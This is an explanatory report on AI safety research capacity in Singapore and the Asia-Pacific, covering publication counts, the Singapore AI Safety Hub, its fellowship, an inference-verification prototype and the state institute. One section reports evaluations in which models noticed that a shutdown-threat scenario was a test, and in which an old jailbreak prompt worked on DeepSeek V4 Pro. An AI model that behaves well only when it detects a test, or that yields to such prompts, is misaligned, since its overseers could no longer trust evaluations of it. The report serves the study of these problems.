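# AI safety research capacity and field-building in Singapore and the wider Asia-Pacific

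## What AI safety field-building is, and where the Asia-Pacific started

AI safety is research and practice that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Field-building expands that research field by recruiting and training people, raising money to pay them, giving them somewhere to work and bringing them together. In Japan, gatherings on AI safety started in 2018. Governments in the region began to take part in 2024, when Japan, Singapore and South Korea set up state institutes. Singapore also has an independent nonprofit centre, which opened later and which outsiders easily confuse with the state institute.

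Much of the research consists of experiments on AI models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers might give a model a hundred hacking tasks inside a sealed network and count how many it completes. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. Interpretability researchers try to work out which signals inside a model produce a given answer. Other researchers change how models are trained. A smaller group studies laws, standards and international agreements. The concern is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

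*Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified papers from machine-learning and AI-ethics venues, found that safety research relies on benchmarks (standard test sets) and model internals, and seldom on evidence from people, audits or systems in use. This matters for anyone starting far from the leading companies, because work on benchmarks and model internals needs computing power and access to good models.

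People disagree about what counts as AI safety. The simplest definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. A sociological paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, traces the AI safety community to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources) and to the study of risks to human survival. Observers often contrast this community with "AI ethics", whose researchers stress harms that AI systems already cause. A count of safety researchers can therefore be small or very large, depending on the definition used.

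Field-building means efforts to grow, shape or improve AI safety as an intellectual community, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. It includes running a course, but not the experiments that graduates later run, which are research. For example, Constellation Institute, a research centre in Berkeley, California, places people in jobs across the field, supports founders of new organisations, helps existing ones grow and convenes researchers who would otherwise work apart. Constellation is also a hub, meaning a physical place with staff and programmes where people from several organisations work on AI safety.

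### Where the researchers are

The most recent count by country comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. It covers published articles, which are a rough stand-in for people. ETO's *AI safety* page counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of the authors' organisations. It ranks the top ten countries both for all articles and for the most-cited ones.

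| Country | All articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13 | 100 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 26.9 | outside top ten |
| Singapore | outside top ten | – | – | 165 |
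| South Korea | outside top ten | – | – | 99 |

Singapore publishes too little to make the first list, but its 165 top-cited articles put it seventh on the second, ahead of India, which publishes far more. Japan took tenth place on the first list with 931 articles, so more than one in six of Singapore's articles must be top-cited, compared with about one in seven for the United States and fewer than one in twenty for India. Singapore's top-cited work is also concentrated, with Nanyang Technological University alone contributing to 75 of the 165 articles. Singapore therefore had a small group of well-cited academics before it had many safety organisations.

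ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the data, explains the method behind these figures. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a corpus of hundreds of millions, using a deliberately broad definition, and warns that the model sometimes picks wrongly. The count leaves out articles that appeared only in Chinese and all unpublished research, and some articles have no record of where their authors work.

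The counts in the two editions are also inconsistent. In the earlier edition, American authors appear on 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. In the later one, they appear on 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, although American output was growing and the later count should have been higher. The classifier or the affiliation records probably changed between editions. The ranking deserves more weight than the counts, but it is weak evidence about work on frontier models in particular.

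A narrower definition of AI safety research gives a much smaller count. *Whose Safety?* found 34 safety papers in 2020 at the venues it covered, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers. Its figures imply about 2,200 papers over the six years, while ETO counts tens of thousands. Part of the gap comes from the choice of venues, and much of the rest presumably comes from how each project defined safety.

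Article counts also don't show how tightly the dedicated safety organisations cluster around two cities outside Asia, San Francisco and London. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, and many of the nonprofits developed a short journey from one or the other. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is based in London but decided to open an American branch. Its *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives the reasons as hiring more top talent, working closely with its American counterpart and engaging with the wider research community. If a well-funded institute in London had reason to open an office there, a volunteer group in Tokyo or Manila will have more reason to be there. The balance between the two cities may be shifting, since Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes the United Kingdom as gaining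 influence.

Part of the explanation applies to AI in general. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a cycle in which companies in rich countries offer better salaries and resources, researchers move to them, and the companies then attract still more money and talent. It cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. The chapter concerns countries that have been poor or marginalised, which fits Indonesia or the Philippines much better than Japan, Australia or Singapore. Rich Asia-Pacific countries lose people too, so national poverty cannot fully explain the losses.

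Computing power is also concentrated in the United States, where Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times the number in any other country. This probably matters less for safety research than it seems to, because a researcher in Singapore with enough money can rent chips in Virginia over the internet. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, but that industry has not by itself given Asia a large safety community.

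Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, called Open Philanthropy (an American foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving) by far the leading grant-maker in the area. They thought it was a mistake that its 2023 hiring round for AI governance posts preferred specialists in the policy of the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. They argued that India and Singapore could affect how safely advanced AI develops if companies train models in data centres there, if local developers adapt freely available models, or if international rules come to matter, since such countries have shaped treaties on climate and patents before. The argument depends on those conditions, and it supports the need for competent regulators and diplomats more directly than the need for laboratories, although regulators also need technical staff to check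 developers' claims.

### What a research community needs

Research capacity is the people, paid positions, computing power, mentors and access to models that a place has for doing research. These depend on each other in a fairly definite order.

Field-building starts with recruits, who are students or working engineers who have heard of AI safety and want to spend time on it. In weeks or months, a course can teach a capable programmer to run a safety experiment. Learning to choose a good research question takes longer and usually requires a mentor, an experienced researcher who reads drafts and tells people when an idea is not worth pursuing. A community takes some years to produce its own mentors, so a new group must bring them in from elsewhere or meet with them over video calls.

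Researchers also need funding, which may come through a job, a university position or a grant. The length of a grant matters a great deal to people who depend on it for their income. Computing power costs money too, though a sum that would be trivial to a company can pay for many small experiments. Researchers need access to models as well. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained parameters, and study its internals. The strongest models are often closed, and outsiders may only be able to send them questions, after release and through whatever filters the company has added. Finally, researchers need an audience, which might be other researchers, a company that changes its model or a ministry that changes a rule.

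Paid posts tend to be where things jam, and simple accounting shows why:

*researchers next year = researchers this year + hires − departures*

*hires = trained candidates or vacant posts, whichever is smaller*

Suppose a city has 20 funded posts and 18 researchers in them. In one year, three researchers leave and the city's courses produce 15 employable graduates. Five graduates fill the open posts and ten find nothing. The following year, three more researchers leave, and the next 15 graduates compete for those three posts with whoever is still waiting. Doubling the size of the courses would not increase the number of working researchers, but funding ten more posts would increase it by ten. In a city with many posts and few candidates, funding more posts adds no researchers until somebody trains people to fill them.

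The accounting is crude in important ways. The number of posts is not fixed, because a strong researcher can create posts for others by winning a grant or founding an organisation. Volunteers do some of the work without holding a post. A graduate who takes an AI safety job in London is a loss to Singapore but not to the field, while one who goes back to advertising software is a loss to both. The loss of a single mentor can reduce the supply of trained people for years.

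The clearest account of people leaving the field for lack of jobs comes from Japan. Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, wrote in 2026 that many people come to Japan from overseas, do independent safety research for about six months, find no funding and leave the field. Koskinen knew about a dozen such people personally and, having spoken with roughly a third of the country's safety community, guessed that the true number was two to four times higher. Some had already completed competitive training programmes elsewhere. This account is one organiser's recollection in a post that appeals for money, and Koskinen acknowledges being an interested party, but it is plausible that a lack of funding drives people out. Koskinen also says that a conference that began in Tokyo moved to Oxford in 2026 because Tokyo lacked the funded groups to keep it.

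### Companies, nonprofits and state institutes

Three kinds of organization create most of the dedicated AI safety jobs. AI companies have the models, the computing power and the highest salaries, but they also have a commercial interest in what their safety teams conclude. Nonprofits funded by philanthropic grants can choose their own questions and publish unwelcome findings, but they depend on a few donors. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* recounts how the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, gave large sums to the AI safety community in 2022 and dissolved the same year when his exchange went bankrupt.

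The third kind is the AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that tests AI systems and advises on their risks. Most AISIs give priority to evaluating models, setting standards and coordinating with other countries, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. One reason to put this work in government is independence. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the British institute's researchers as looking for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Governments also have information that nonprofits lack, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points to the institutes' access to national security information.

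Government AI safety institutes differ widely in funding and access to models. News Times' *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in AI* (2026) puts government backing for the British institute at £360 million, while its American counterpart was to receive about 10 million US dollars in 2026 (a single year's money, so the two sums are not directly comparable). The British institute was also the only government organisation outside the United States that received Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, so no state institute in the Asia-Pacific received it. A government that sets up an institute still needs a company's consent to gain access to the most capable models.

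Universities span this division. The ten largest producers in ETO's tally are universities, companies and, in one case, China's national academy of sciences; none is a nonprofit or state institute dedicated to safety. Field-builders in Asia therefore start with academics already working nearby, many of whom may not consider themselves part of an AI safety community.

### Beginnings in the region

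According to Koskinen, AI safety gatherings in Japan started in 2018 and became much more regular once AI Safety Tokyo formed in January 2023. Groups for education, governance and research followed. The Japanese government launched its AI safety institute on 14 February 2024. Later that year, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia were among the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum for the new government institutes. China and India have since formed their own institutes.

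The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) came after the first state institutes. At its launch party, SASH described itself as a co-working, events and community space for people in AI safety. It scheduled its first residential fellowship for September to December 2026. One speaker at the party worked for FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit that announced in July 2026 that it was opening an office in Singapore (*FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*).

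SASH is an independent nonprofit, separate from the Singapore AISI, that gives researchers a place to work and runs programmes for them. It has no official powers and does not speak for the government. The government designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the Singapore AISI, the state's institute. The centre works in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that runs much of the state's AI safety work. The institute's tasks include technical research, developing policy and dealing with other countries' institutes. People from the two sides do meet, and staff of both SASH and IMDA are listed under their own organisations as contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international agenda for the field.

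## The Singapore AI Safety Hub

SASH started in early 2025 as a local community group. At the end of that year it had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. By the autumn of 2026 it had ten, planned to reach twenty within months, and described itself as an international research organisation. These figures come from *Head of Operations*, a SASH job advert with a closing date of 8 October 2026. The advert was written to attract applicants, and SASH is the only source for many of the achievements in it.

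### Founding, legal form and leadership

Miro Plueckebaum founded SASH while working part-time at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025), his profile from a Singapore government AI conference that April, lists both roles. He had previously been a product lead in Singapore and Beijing for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and had worked at Conjecture, a London AI company.

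Singapore AI Safety Hub Ltd. was registered on 29 December 2025 and has four officers, according to Scam.SG, a website that compiles public data on Singapore businesses. So for nearly all of 2025, SASH either had no legal entity or worked through someone else's. The company is limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders, and the members promise to pay a fixed sum if it fails. Nonprofits in Singapore often use this form, although charity status requires a separate registration.

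During that year SASH looked for a founding executive director. Its job advert, *Executive Director*, listed the duties as setting the organisation's direction, raising money, building relationships with people in AI governance, bringing existing training courses to Singapore and creating a residency for visiting researchers. The director would also oversee the co-working space, events, accounts and legal paperwork. SASH asked for six to ten years' experience and preferred candidates who had raised more than $500,000 for a mission-driven organisation. It offered SGD 120,000 to 150,000 a year, required the director to work on site and would not sponsor a visa. The job was very broad and the pool of candidates was small, since few residents of Singapore had run an AI safety organisation before.

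A year later, SASH named two leaders, neither of them an executive director. Plueckebaum, who lived mainly in London, was managing director. Vivian Leung, who had spent 12 years in the United Nations and other multilateral bodies, was director of programmes in Singapore. Perhaps no suitable candidate applied, or the founder decided to do the job himself. SASH also changed its terms. It expected to pay its head of operations, who would take over much of the administration, US$125,000 to US$175,000 or more, allowed remote work and offered to sponsor a visa in Singapore or Britain. The bottom of that range is higher than the most it had offered its director in 2025.

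### The space and the events

SASH held its launch party at 22 Cross Street, on the edge of Chinatown, and 112 people attended. The programme was five short talks by people SASH introduced as existing members. James Chua of Truthful AI spoke about building AI that does not lie, and Siao Si Looi of FAR.AI spoke about research that is too expensive for universities and too early for companies. Clement Neo of Apart Research covered interpretability, hackathons and research incubation. Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society discussed governance, and Nicholas Chen of PlethorAI discussed the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own).

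Several of those organisations are based mainly overseas. Someone in Singapore can work remotely for a nonprofit in Berkeley, but they have nobody at the next desk to read a draft or point out a bug in an experiment. The shared office is largely meant to solve this problem, and it does so cheaply, without SASH paying their salaries.

The location also puts SASH near engineers who do not work on safety. Lorong AI, a co-working hub for AI practitioners of all kinds, has the same street address, and its calendar included a paper club that SASH and Neo ran on research into the internals of Claude, Anthropic's model. SASH and BlueDot Impact, which offers introductory courses, aimed their *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore* at an even wider group, inviting BlueDot's former students, technologists, civic leaders and anyone curious about the effects of AI. Attendance figures for such recruitment events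 show local interest, but they do not measure how many guests later did any research.

SASH intends to move to a permanent office for up to 40 people. W.Media's *Singapore to build Kampong AI, its first AI park* lists SASH among the organisations interested in a new site with room for up to 70 companies and 200 homes in an adjacent block. The developer expects to finish in 2028, so SASH will need somewhere else until then even if it moves there.

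### From a residency to a fellowship

The residency in the 2025 advert was for top experts. The director would recruit them and help them define research projects and find collaborators. SASH's 2026 account of its programmes mentions fellowships and events but no residency. SASH did launch a residential programme, the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship, but it is for people at an earlier stage. This was probably a sensible change for a small organisation. An established researcher has little reason to leave a good job for three months, while someone trying to enter the field may have a strong reason to do so.

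SASH set these terms for the first cohort:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Dates | 21 September to 4 December 2026, full-time and in Singapore |
| Application deadline | 10 July 2026 |
| Stipend | SGD 5,000 a month |
| Living and travel | Housing, plus travel to and from Singapore |
| Computing power | Up to USD 30,000 per project |
| Supervision | Weekly advice from a mentor, and a research manager |
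| Subjects | Technical safety, governance of AI agents, loss of control over AI, experiments that inform governance |
| Output | A paper, a policy brief or a blog post |

The mentors come from both Western and Chinese research. SASH confirmed mentors from the Oxford Martin initiative, FAR.AI, Lucid Computing (which develops ways to verify the use of AI chips) and the International AI Safety Report, as well as from Tsinghua University, Fudan University and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Others come from the National University of Singapore (NUS). HeySuccess' listing for applicants, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, names Ryan Kidd as the programme's adviser. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, an American programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

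The computing budget is generous for this kind of work. If a high-end AI chip costs US$2.50 an hour to rent, US$30,000 buys 12,000 hours, enough to run six chips day and night for the whole fellowship. That is too little to train a frontier model but plenty to test existing models or retrain small ones. Time is more limited. The fellowship, which SASH calls a three-month programme, has eleven working weeks for fellows to settle on a question, run experiments and write up the result with a mentor who may be in another country.

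The first fellows were a few weeks into their projects by mid-October 2026, so there were no finished results to judge. After December, the best evidence will be whether Chinese and Western researchers complete joint work they would not otherwise have done, and how many fellows are still doing research six months later.

SASH also reports that its programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants per cohort and that former participants now work in government, at frontier AI companies and at safety organisations. The fellowship has no former participants yet, so the claim about where they work must refer to other programmes. The number of applicants shows demand for places, but reading 6,000 applications at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year for one of SASH's ten staff.

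### The inference verification prototype

Since December 2025, SASH has also been doing its own technical research. Its most visible product is a device for demonstrating inference verification. Inference is the process of running a trained model on chips to answer a prompt. Inference verification means checking that the chips ran the model and computations their operator declared.

Such checks matter most when two parties want an agreement but do not trust each other. If two governments agree that certain data centres will run only approved models, inspectors can count the chips but cannot tell by looking at them which models they are running. Plueckebaum made the political case for such checks in a September 2026 Business Times article, *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed placing outside auditors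 in their companies. He welcomes the auditors but argues that self-policing cannot remove the companies' commercial conflict of interest, and that countries could coordinate the pace of AI development only with verification methods that all of them trust. He proposes Singapore as a place to bring the parties together and test the methods.

In its advert, SASH calls the device the world's first portable, physical proof of concept for inference verification. It has used the device to explain the idea to senior policymakers and AI company employees from the United States, China, Europe and Singapore, and reportedly showed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The advert does not explain the design. In general, though, a system of this type works roughly as follows, going by *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence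 Research Institute, an American nonprofit:

1. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, records what enters and leaves the chips.
2. The operator commits to a record of the computations, for instance by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and cannot change the record afterwards without being caught.
3. The verifier picks a few entries from the record at random.
4. Trusted machines with no outside connection run the declared model again on the same inputs. Their isolation keeps private prompts and the model itself from leaking.
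5. The verifier compares the new results with the recorded ones. If they do not match, the operator may have run a different model or falsified the record.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If an operator has falsified a fraction *f* of the entries and the verifier rechecks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

provided that the recheck always exposes a false entry. When one entry in a hundred is false, rechecking 300 gives a 95% chance of catching the operator, however long the full record is. When only one in ten thousand is false, the same 300 checks give a 3% chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a data centre that routinely runs a forbidden model and poor at detecting a single forbidden query.

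Step 5 is hard because results don't always match even when the operator is honest. Chips may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the total very slightly through rounding. This occasionally changes which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer changes with it. A verifier that requires identical output will wrongly flag honest operators, but one that tolerates too much variation may miss a cheaper, compressed copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025), a paper largely from MATS, addresses how to verify inference despite this nondeterminism.

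The alternative is to force every run to be identical. A reader commenting on the forum version of the proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objects that this requires exact repeatability from the mathematical libraries, the compiler, the links between chips and all custom code. Any software update could break that repeatability without anyone noticing. The commenter accepts that people have made one model's inference repeatable, but doing the same permanently for all training and inference on a large fleet of chips would be a far bigger engineering job. A portable device would evidently be one of the easier cases.

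Some modern chips offer another option, confidential computing, in which the hardware proves that the expected model is loaded and that nobody has tampered with the code. *AViD Workshop 2026*, on FAR.AI's website, notes that everyone must trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, and that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited. That makes it an awkward basis for an agreement between China and the United States when the chips are American designs.

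Even a perfect recheck leaves large gaps. It confirms that the sampled answers came from the declared model, but that model may still be dangerous. It also covers only the chips behind the tap, so an operator could break the rules in a building that the inspectors do not know about.

The wider technology is also some way from use. In mid-2026 Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reported good progress on the underlying algorithms but very little on deploying them. It rated the security of the rechecking servers, the installation of the taps and the physical audits as not on track, and nobody had begun red-teaming the rechecking step. Lucid sells products meant to fill this gap and was proposing a project to close it, so it had reason to stress the problem, but it was also giving an unflattering assessment of its own field. For now SASH's prototype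 is a teaching aid. Officials who have watched it detect a swapped model can ask better questions about a treaty, and for that purpose fitting in a suitcase matters more than resisting attack.

### Neo Research and the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

SASH's clearest case of incubation is Neo Research, a laboratory that tests the safety of AI models. Its founder, Clement Neo, had spoken for Apart Research at the launch party. In *Does AI pose an existential threat to humanity?*, a Straits Times podcast from September 2026, Zachariah introduces him as a research adviser at SASH and a former research engineer at the Singapore AISI. SASH gave Neo a base and administrative help until the work was large enough to stand alone, and its next head of operations will have to set up Neo Research as a separate company.

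The laboratory became known for testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in April 2026. SASH lists the work among its achievements, and The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports the main figures. Neo Research adapted a test by Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or plans to shut it down. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would notice that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with real users.

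V4 Pro scored 17% for evaluation awareness. Two other Chinese models scored higher, with Zhipu's GLM 5.1 at 39% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 60%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%, so the headline's focus on Chinese models is misleading. Neo attributed the remaining difference to Western companies such as Anthropic having researched this kind of risk much more.

A model can recognise a test without changing its answers, although The Next Web treats a high score as meaning that it did both. V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised the fiction but didn't consistently act on that knowledge, and the researchers attributed its low score to weaker reasoning. The low score therefore doesn't make V4 Pro the safest of the four, but if anything it makes the results of its other safety tests slightly more credible.

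Neo Research tested a three-year-old, widely known type of prompt for getting a model to ignore its safety training. It worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. V4 Pro's failure is more worrying than failure against a new attack would be, because DeepSeek had had years to prepare for this one.

The laboratory also estimated that V4 Pro's hacking ability was three to six months behind that of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. DeepSeek had made a similar estimate about itself, but tests by CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI, give reason to treat DeepSeek's own figures with caution. DeepSeek's technical report had put V4 level with leading American models on many benchmarks. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, found weaker performance on several that the report had left out, including a cybersecurity one. This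 does not refute Neo Research's estimate, since the two groups used different tests, but any estimate of the gap in months depends heavily on the choice of tests.

SASH claims to have published the first comprehensive, independent frontier safety evaluations of a frontier Chinese model. Given CAISI's work, this may be true if "independent" excludes governments and "comprehensive" excludes tests that mostly measure ability. Neo Research is certainly independent of DeepSeek and the American government, but not of SASH, whose managing director co-founded it, so SASH is praising its own project.

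### Did the hub bring FAR.AI to Singapore?

In July 2026, FAR.AI announced a Singapore office, which it calls its Asia Center of Excellence. This looks like a sign that SASH is working as a hub, since a working hub should attract established organisations. FAR.AI already had close ties to SASH. One of its employees had been a SASH member from the beginning, and it supplies mentors for the fellowship.

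FAR.AI's chief growth officer, Edward Yee, attributes the opening of its Singapore office to relationships with IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and NUS. The announcement, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, does not mention SASH. With IMDA, FAR.AI is testing how chatbots try to persuade people, so that the agency can judge the risk to vulnerable users. It had worked with the Cyber Security Agency on *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper that it presented in Singapore in 2025, and with Mohan Kankanhalli, a professor at NUS. On this account, the government and a university gave FAR.AI reasons to come, and SASH at most made the move more convenient.

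A press release is weak evidence about motives. An organisation that wants to work with ministries will thank them, and SASH may have made introductions that nobody recorded. The order of events doesn't settle whether SASH drew FAR.AI to Singapore either. FAR.AI announced an office about a year and a half after SASH opened, but Singapore's government was expanding its AI safety work over the same period, which could have both attracted FAR.AI and helped SASH grow. FAR.AI's early presence may also have strengthened SASH more than SASH strengthened FAR.AI.

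Other organisations came to Singapore for reasons that had little to do with the hub. Anthropic opened an office there on 14 October 2026 and signed a cooperation agreement with the government that covers model evaluation and incident response. In CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*, the company's regional manager says the new team's main focus is selling to customers. OpenAI and Microsoft had made agreements with Singapore earlier in the year. Since Singapore attracts so many AI organisations, FAR.AI might well have come without the hub.

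The case for SASH would be stronger if FAR.AI hired its Singapore staff from SASH's programmes, or if several small safety groups chose Singapore over Tokyo or Seoul, which also have state institutes, and gave the hub as their reason. Neo Research is better evidence for SASH than FAR.AI is, because the hub clearly contributed to it.

### What a nonprofit hub can and cannot do

SASH's main advantage over a ministry is that it speaks only for itself. If IMDA announced that a Chinese company's model had failed an old and simple attack, Beijing could take it as a statement by the Singapore government, whereas the same finding published by Neo Research is one laboratory's result. This independence also lets a researcher from Tsinghua and one from Oxford discuss verification at SASH without either government having agreed to a dialogue.

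SASH's advantage over a university is mostly speed. Applications for the fellowship closed on 10 July and the fellows started on 21 September, a little over ten weeks later. A university would normally have to enrol them in a degree or hire them as staff, and would struggle to accept a blog post as the result. SASH can also give a desk to someone whose employer is in another country, and can turn a promising project into a new organisation. Its training of researchers is less distinctive, because developing talent is also an official aim of the Digital Trust Centre, according to Singapore AISI's *About us*.

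SASH has no official powers, though, so it cannot make a company let an inspector into a data centre. Anthropic's agreement on model evaluation is with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, and SASH, as a nonprofit, would have to be invited to take part. SASH has some standing with governments, and says it has published research on cyber risk and the governance of AI agents jointly with the governments of Singapore and South Korea. But that standing depends on goodwill, which a change of minister or an embarrassing report could end.

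The organisation is also very new. It says about 80% of its main achievements came in the eight months before the 2026 advert. It still lacks many internal systems, and the head of operations is to introduce goal-setting, performance reviews and better security practices while the staff doubles. Security is the most pressing, because a group that tests powerful models and works with both American and Chinese partners is an obvious target for spies.

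Visiting fellows do not make up for a shortage of permanent staff. Twelve fellows working for eleven weeks contribute about two and a half years of full-time research, roughly what three employees would do in a year. But the fellows' housing and stipends stop in December, while employees would still be in Singapore the following year to mentor the next group. A fellow from abroad who wants to stay needs an employer willing to sponsor a work visa. SASH now offers sponsorship for at least some of its posts, but it has only a few jobs to offer.

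Some of SASH's growth may happen outside Singapore. It is registering a British charity called Seabridge AI, considering a London office and planning a new name to suit a more global organisation. These moves could bring in money and mentors that Singapore cannot supply. But the managing director already lives mainly in London, and other staff work remotely. If most of the next ten recruits also work from outside Singapore, SASH will double in size but add few researchers there.

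## Singapore's government programme: a safety institute, research grants and accredited testers

Much of SASH's growth may happen abroad, but the government's programme has to build capacity in Singapore. It consists of a state institute at a university, a large budget for AI research of all kinds, and a scheme that approves private firms to test AI products. Product testing has advanced furthest. The government has promised to invest in AI safety research but hasn't said how much, and it has announced no firm arrangement for examining the strongest models before release.

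### How the state institute is put together

The government gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which already had funding and a research programme, instead of building an institute from scratch. The centre leads the technical work, while IMDA handles policy and foreign partners. The institute's size is hard to judge because the centre also does other work.

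According to Singapore AISI, the centre's main grant was S$50 million (about US$39 million) from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the state's research funder. It started on 1 October 2022, well before Singapore had a safety institute, and was for "trust technologies", which include AI safety but also ways for businesses to share data without exposing it. The centre was to fund university research, help companies turn it into products, run a trial environment for data sharing and train 100 researchers in digital trust. AI safety therefore received at most S$50 million from this grant, and probably much less. IMDA may also spend its own money on the institute. Even the full grant is small compared with the £360 million behind the British institute.

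The institute began with four areas of interest:

- testing and evaluation
- safe design, development and deployment of models
- content assurance, which presumably means telling AI-made material from human work and tracing harmful material to its source
- governance and policy

Singapore AISI has listed six research projects as relevant to these areas. NTU runs three, the state research agency A*STAR runs two and NUS runs one. Their subjects include hallucination (a model stating false things with confidence), unfair treatment of social groups, toxic output from image generators and methods for explaining a model's decisions. An NTU project on verifying computations when somebody is trying to cheat addresses a problem similar to the one behind SASH's demonstration device. Most of the others concern everyday AI reliability, and researchers might well have proposed them without a safety institute.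 One of the institute's research themes, giving language models specialist knowledge, would mainly make models more useful.

The research topics in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Our Work* are closer to those of the wider field. They include interpretability, mathematical proofs of safety and machine unlearning, which is the removal of particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, from a trained model. The institute also develops testing tools and helps write policy on red-teaming and on testing AI agents.

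The safety institute's most visible output so far is a series of joint tests with other countries' institutes, mainly on how models behave in different languages and how agents handle private data. It has also begun to study how AI affects its users, including emotional dependency on chatbots and the habit of letting AI think for them. This work suits a small institute because a team can do much of it with models that anyone can buy access to.

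The institute's public description of itself includes neither a headcount nor an annual budget. SASH, which has a far smaller public role, reports having ten staff. Without a headcount, outsiders can't tell whether the state institute has five or fifty people working full-time on AI safety, or how many of NTU's researchers would do the same work if it weren't part of the institute.

### What the S$1 billion is for

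Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced a much larger sum on 24 January 2026. As The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* reports, it pays for public AI research from 2025 to 2030 and follows more than S$500 million for 2019 to 2023. The money has three uses:

- **Fundamental research.** The government will set up research centres of excellence in public research institutions, where teams will spend years on hard questions and share their results openly.
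- **Applied research.** Engineers and scientists will use AI on practical problems in manufacturing, trade, health and city planning.
- **Talent.** The money will pay for scholarships, student research and visiting professorships, among other things.

The research centres have four priorities: AI that uses less computing power and data, responsible AI, new methods of building AI, and general-purpose AI. Safety research fits most naturally under responsible AI, which The Straits Times describes as designing systems that guard against malicious use, such as the production of harmful content. That description covers misuse but doesn't obviously cover a model that pursues goals nobody gave it. Research on general-purpose AI could just as easily produce more capable models as safer ones.

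The government has not published the share for responsible AI. If the S$1 billion were split evenly, with a third going to fundamental research and a quarter of that to responsible AI, the field would get about S$83 million, or nearly S$17 million a year. That could pay for a group of researchers many times the size of SASH. But nothing suggests that the split will be even, and the centres could spend much of a responsible AI budget on fairness or on detecting fake images. Public institutions will host the centres, so a nonprofit such as SASH could not host one but could join a project as a partner.

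On 20 May 2026, the Singapore Government published an update of its national AI strategy with more explicit commitments. The government promised to help lead the writing of international standards, make Singapore a regional hub for testing AI, and invest in AI safety and security research, partly through the new centres. It also said it would assess whether the country needs a general AI law, having so far relied mostly on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors.

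These promises are vaguer than the strategy's targets for the use of AI. The government wants to help 10,000 businesses adopt AI and 100,000 workers combine it with their existing expertise, both within three years. It set no numerical target for safety researchers or safety funding. The strategy could encourage a university department to hire a specialist in AI safety, but it reserves no post for one.

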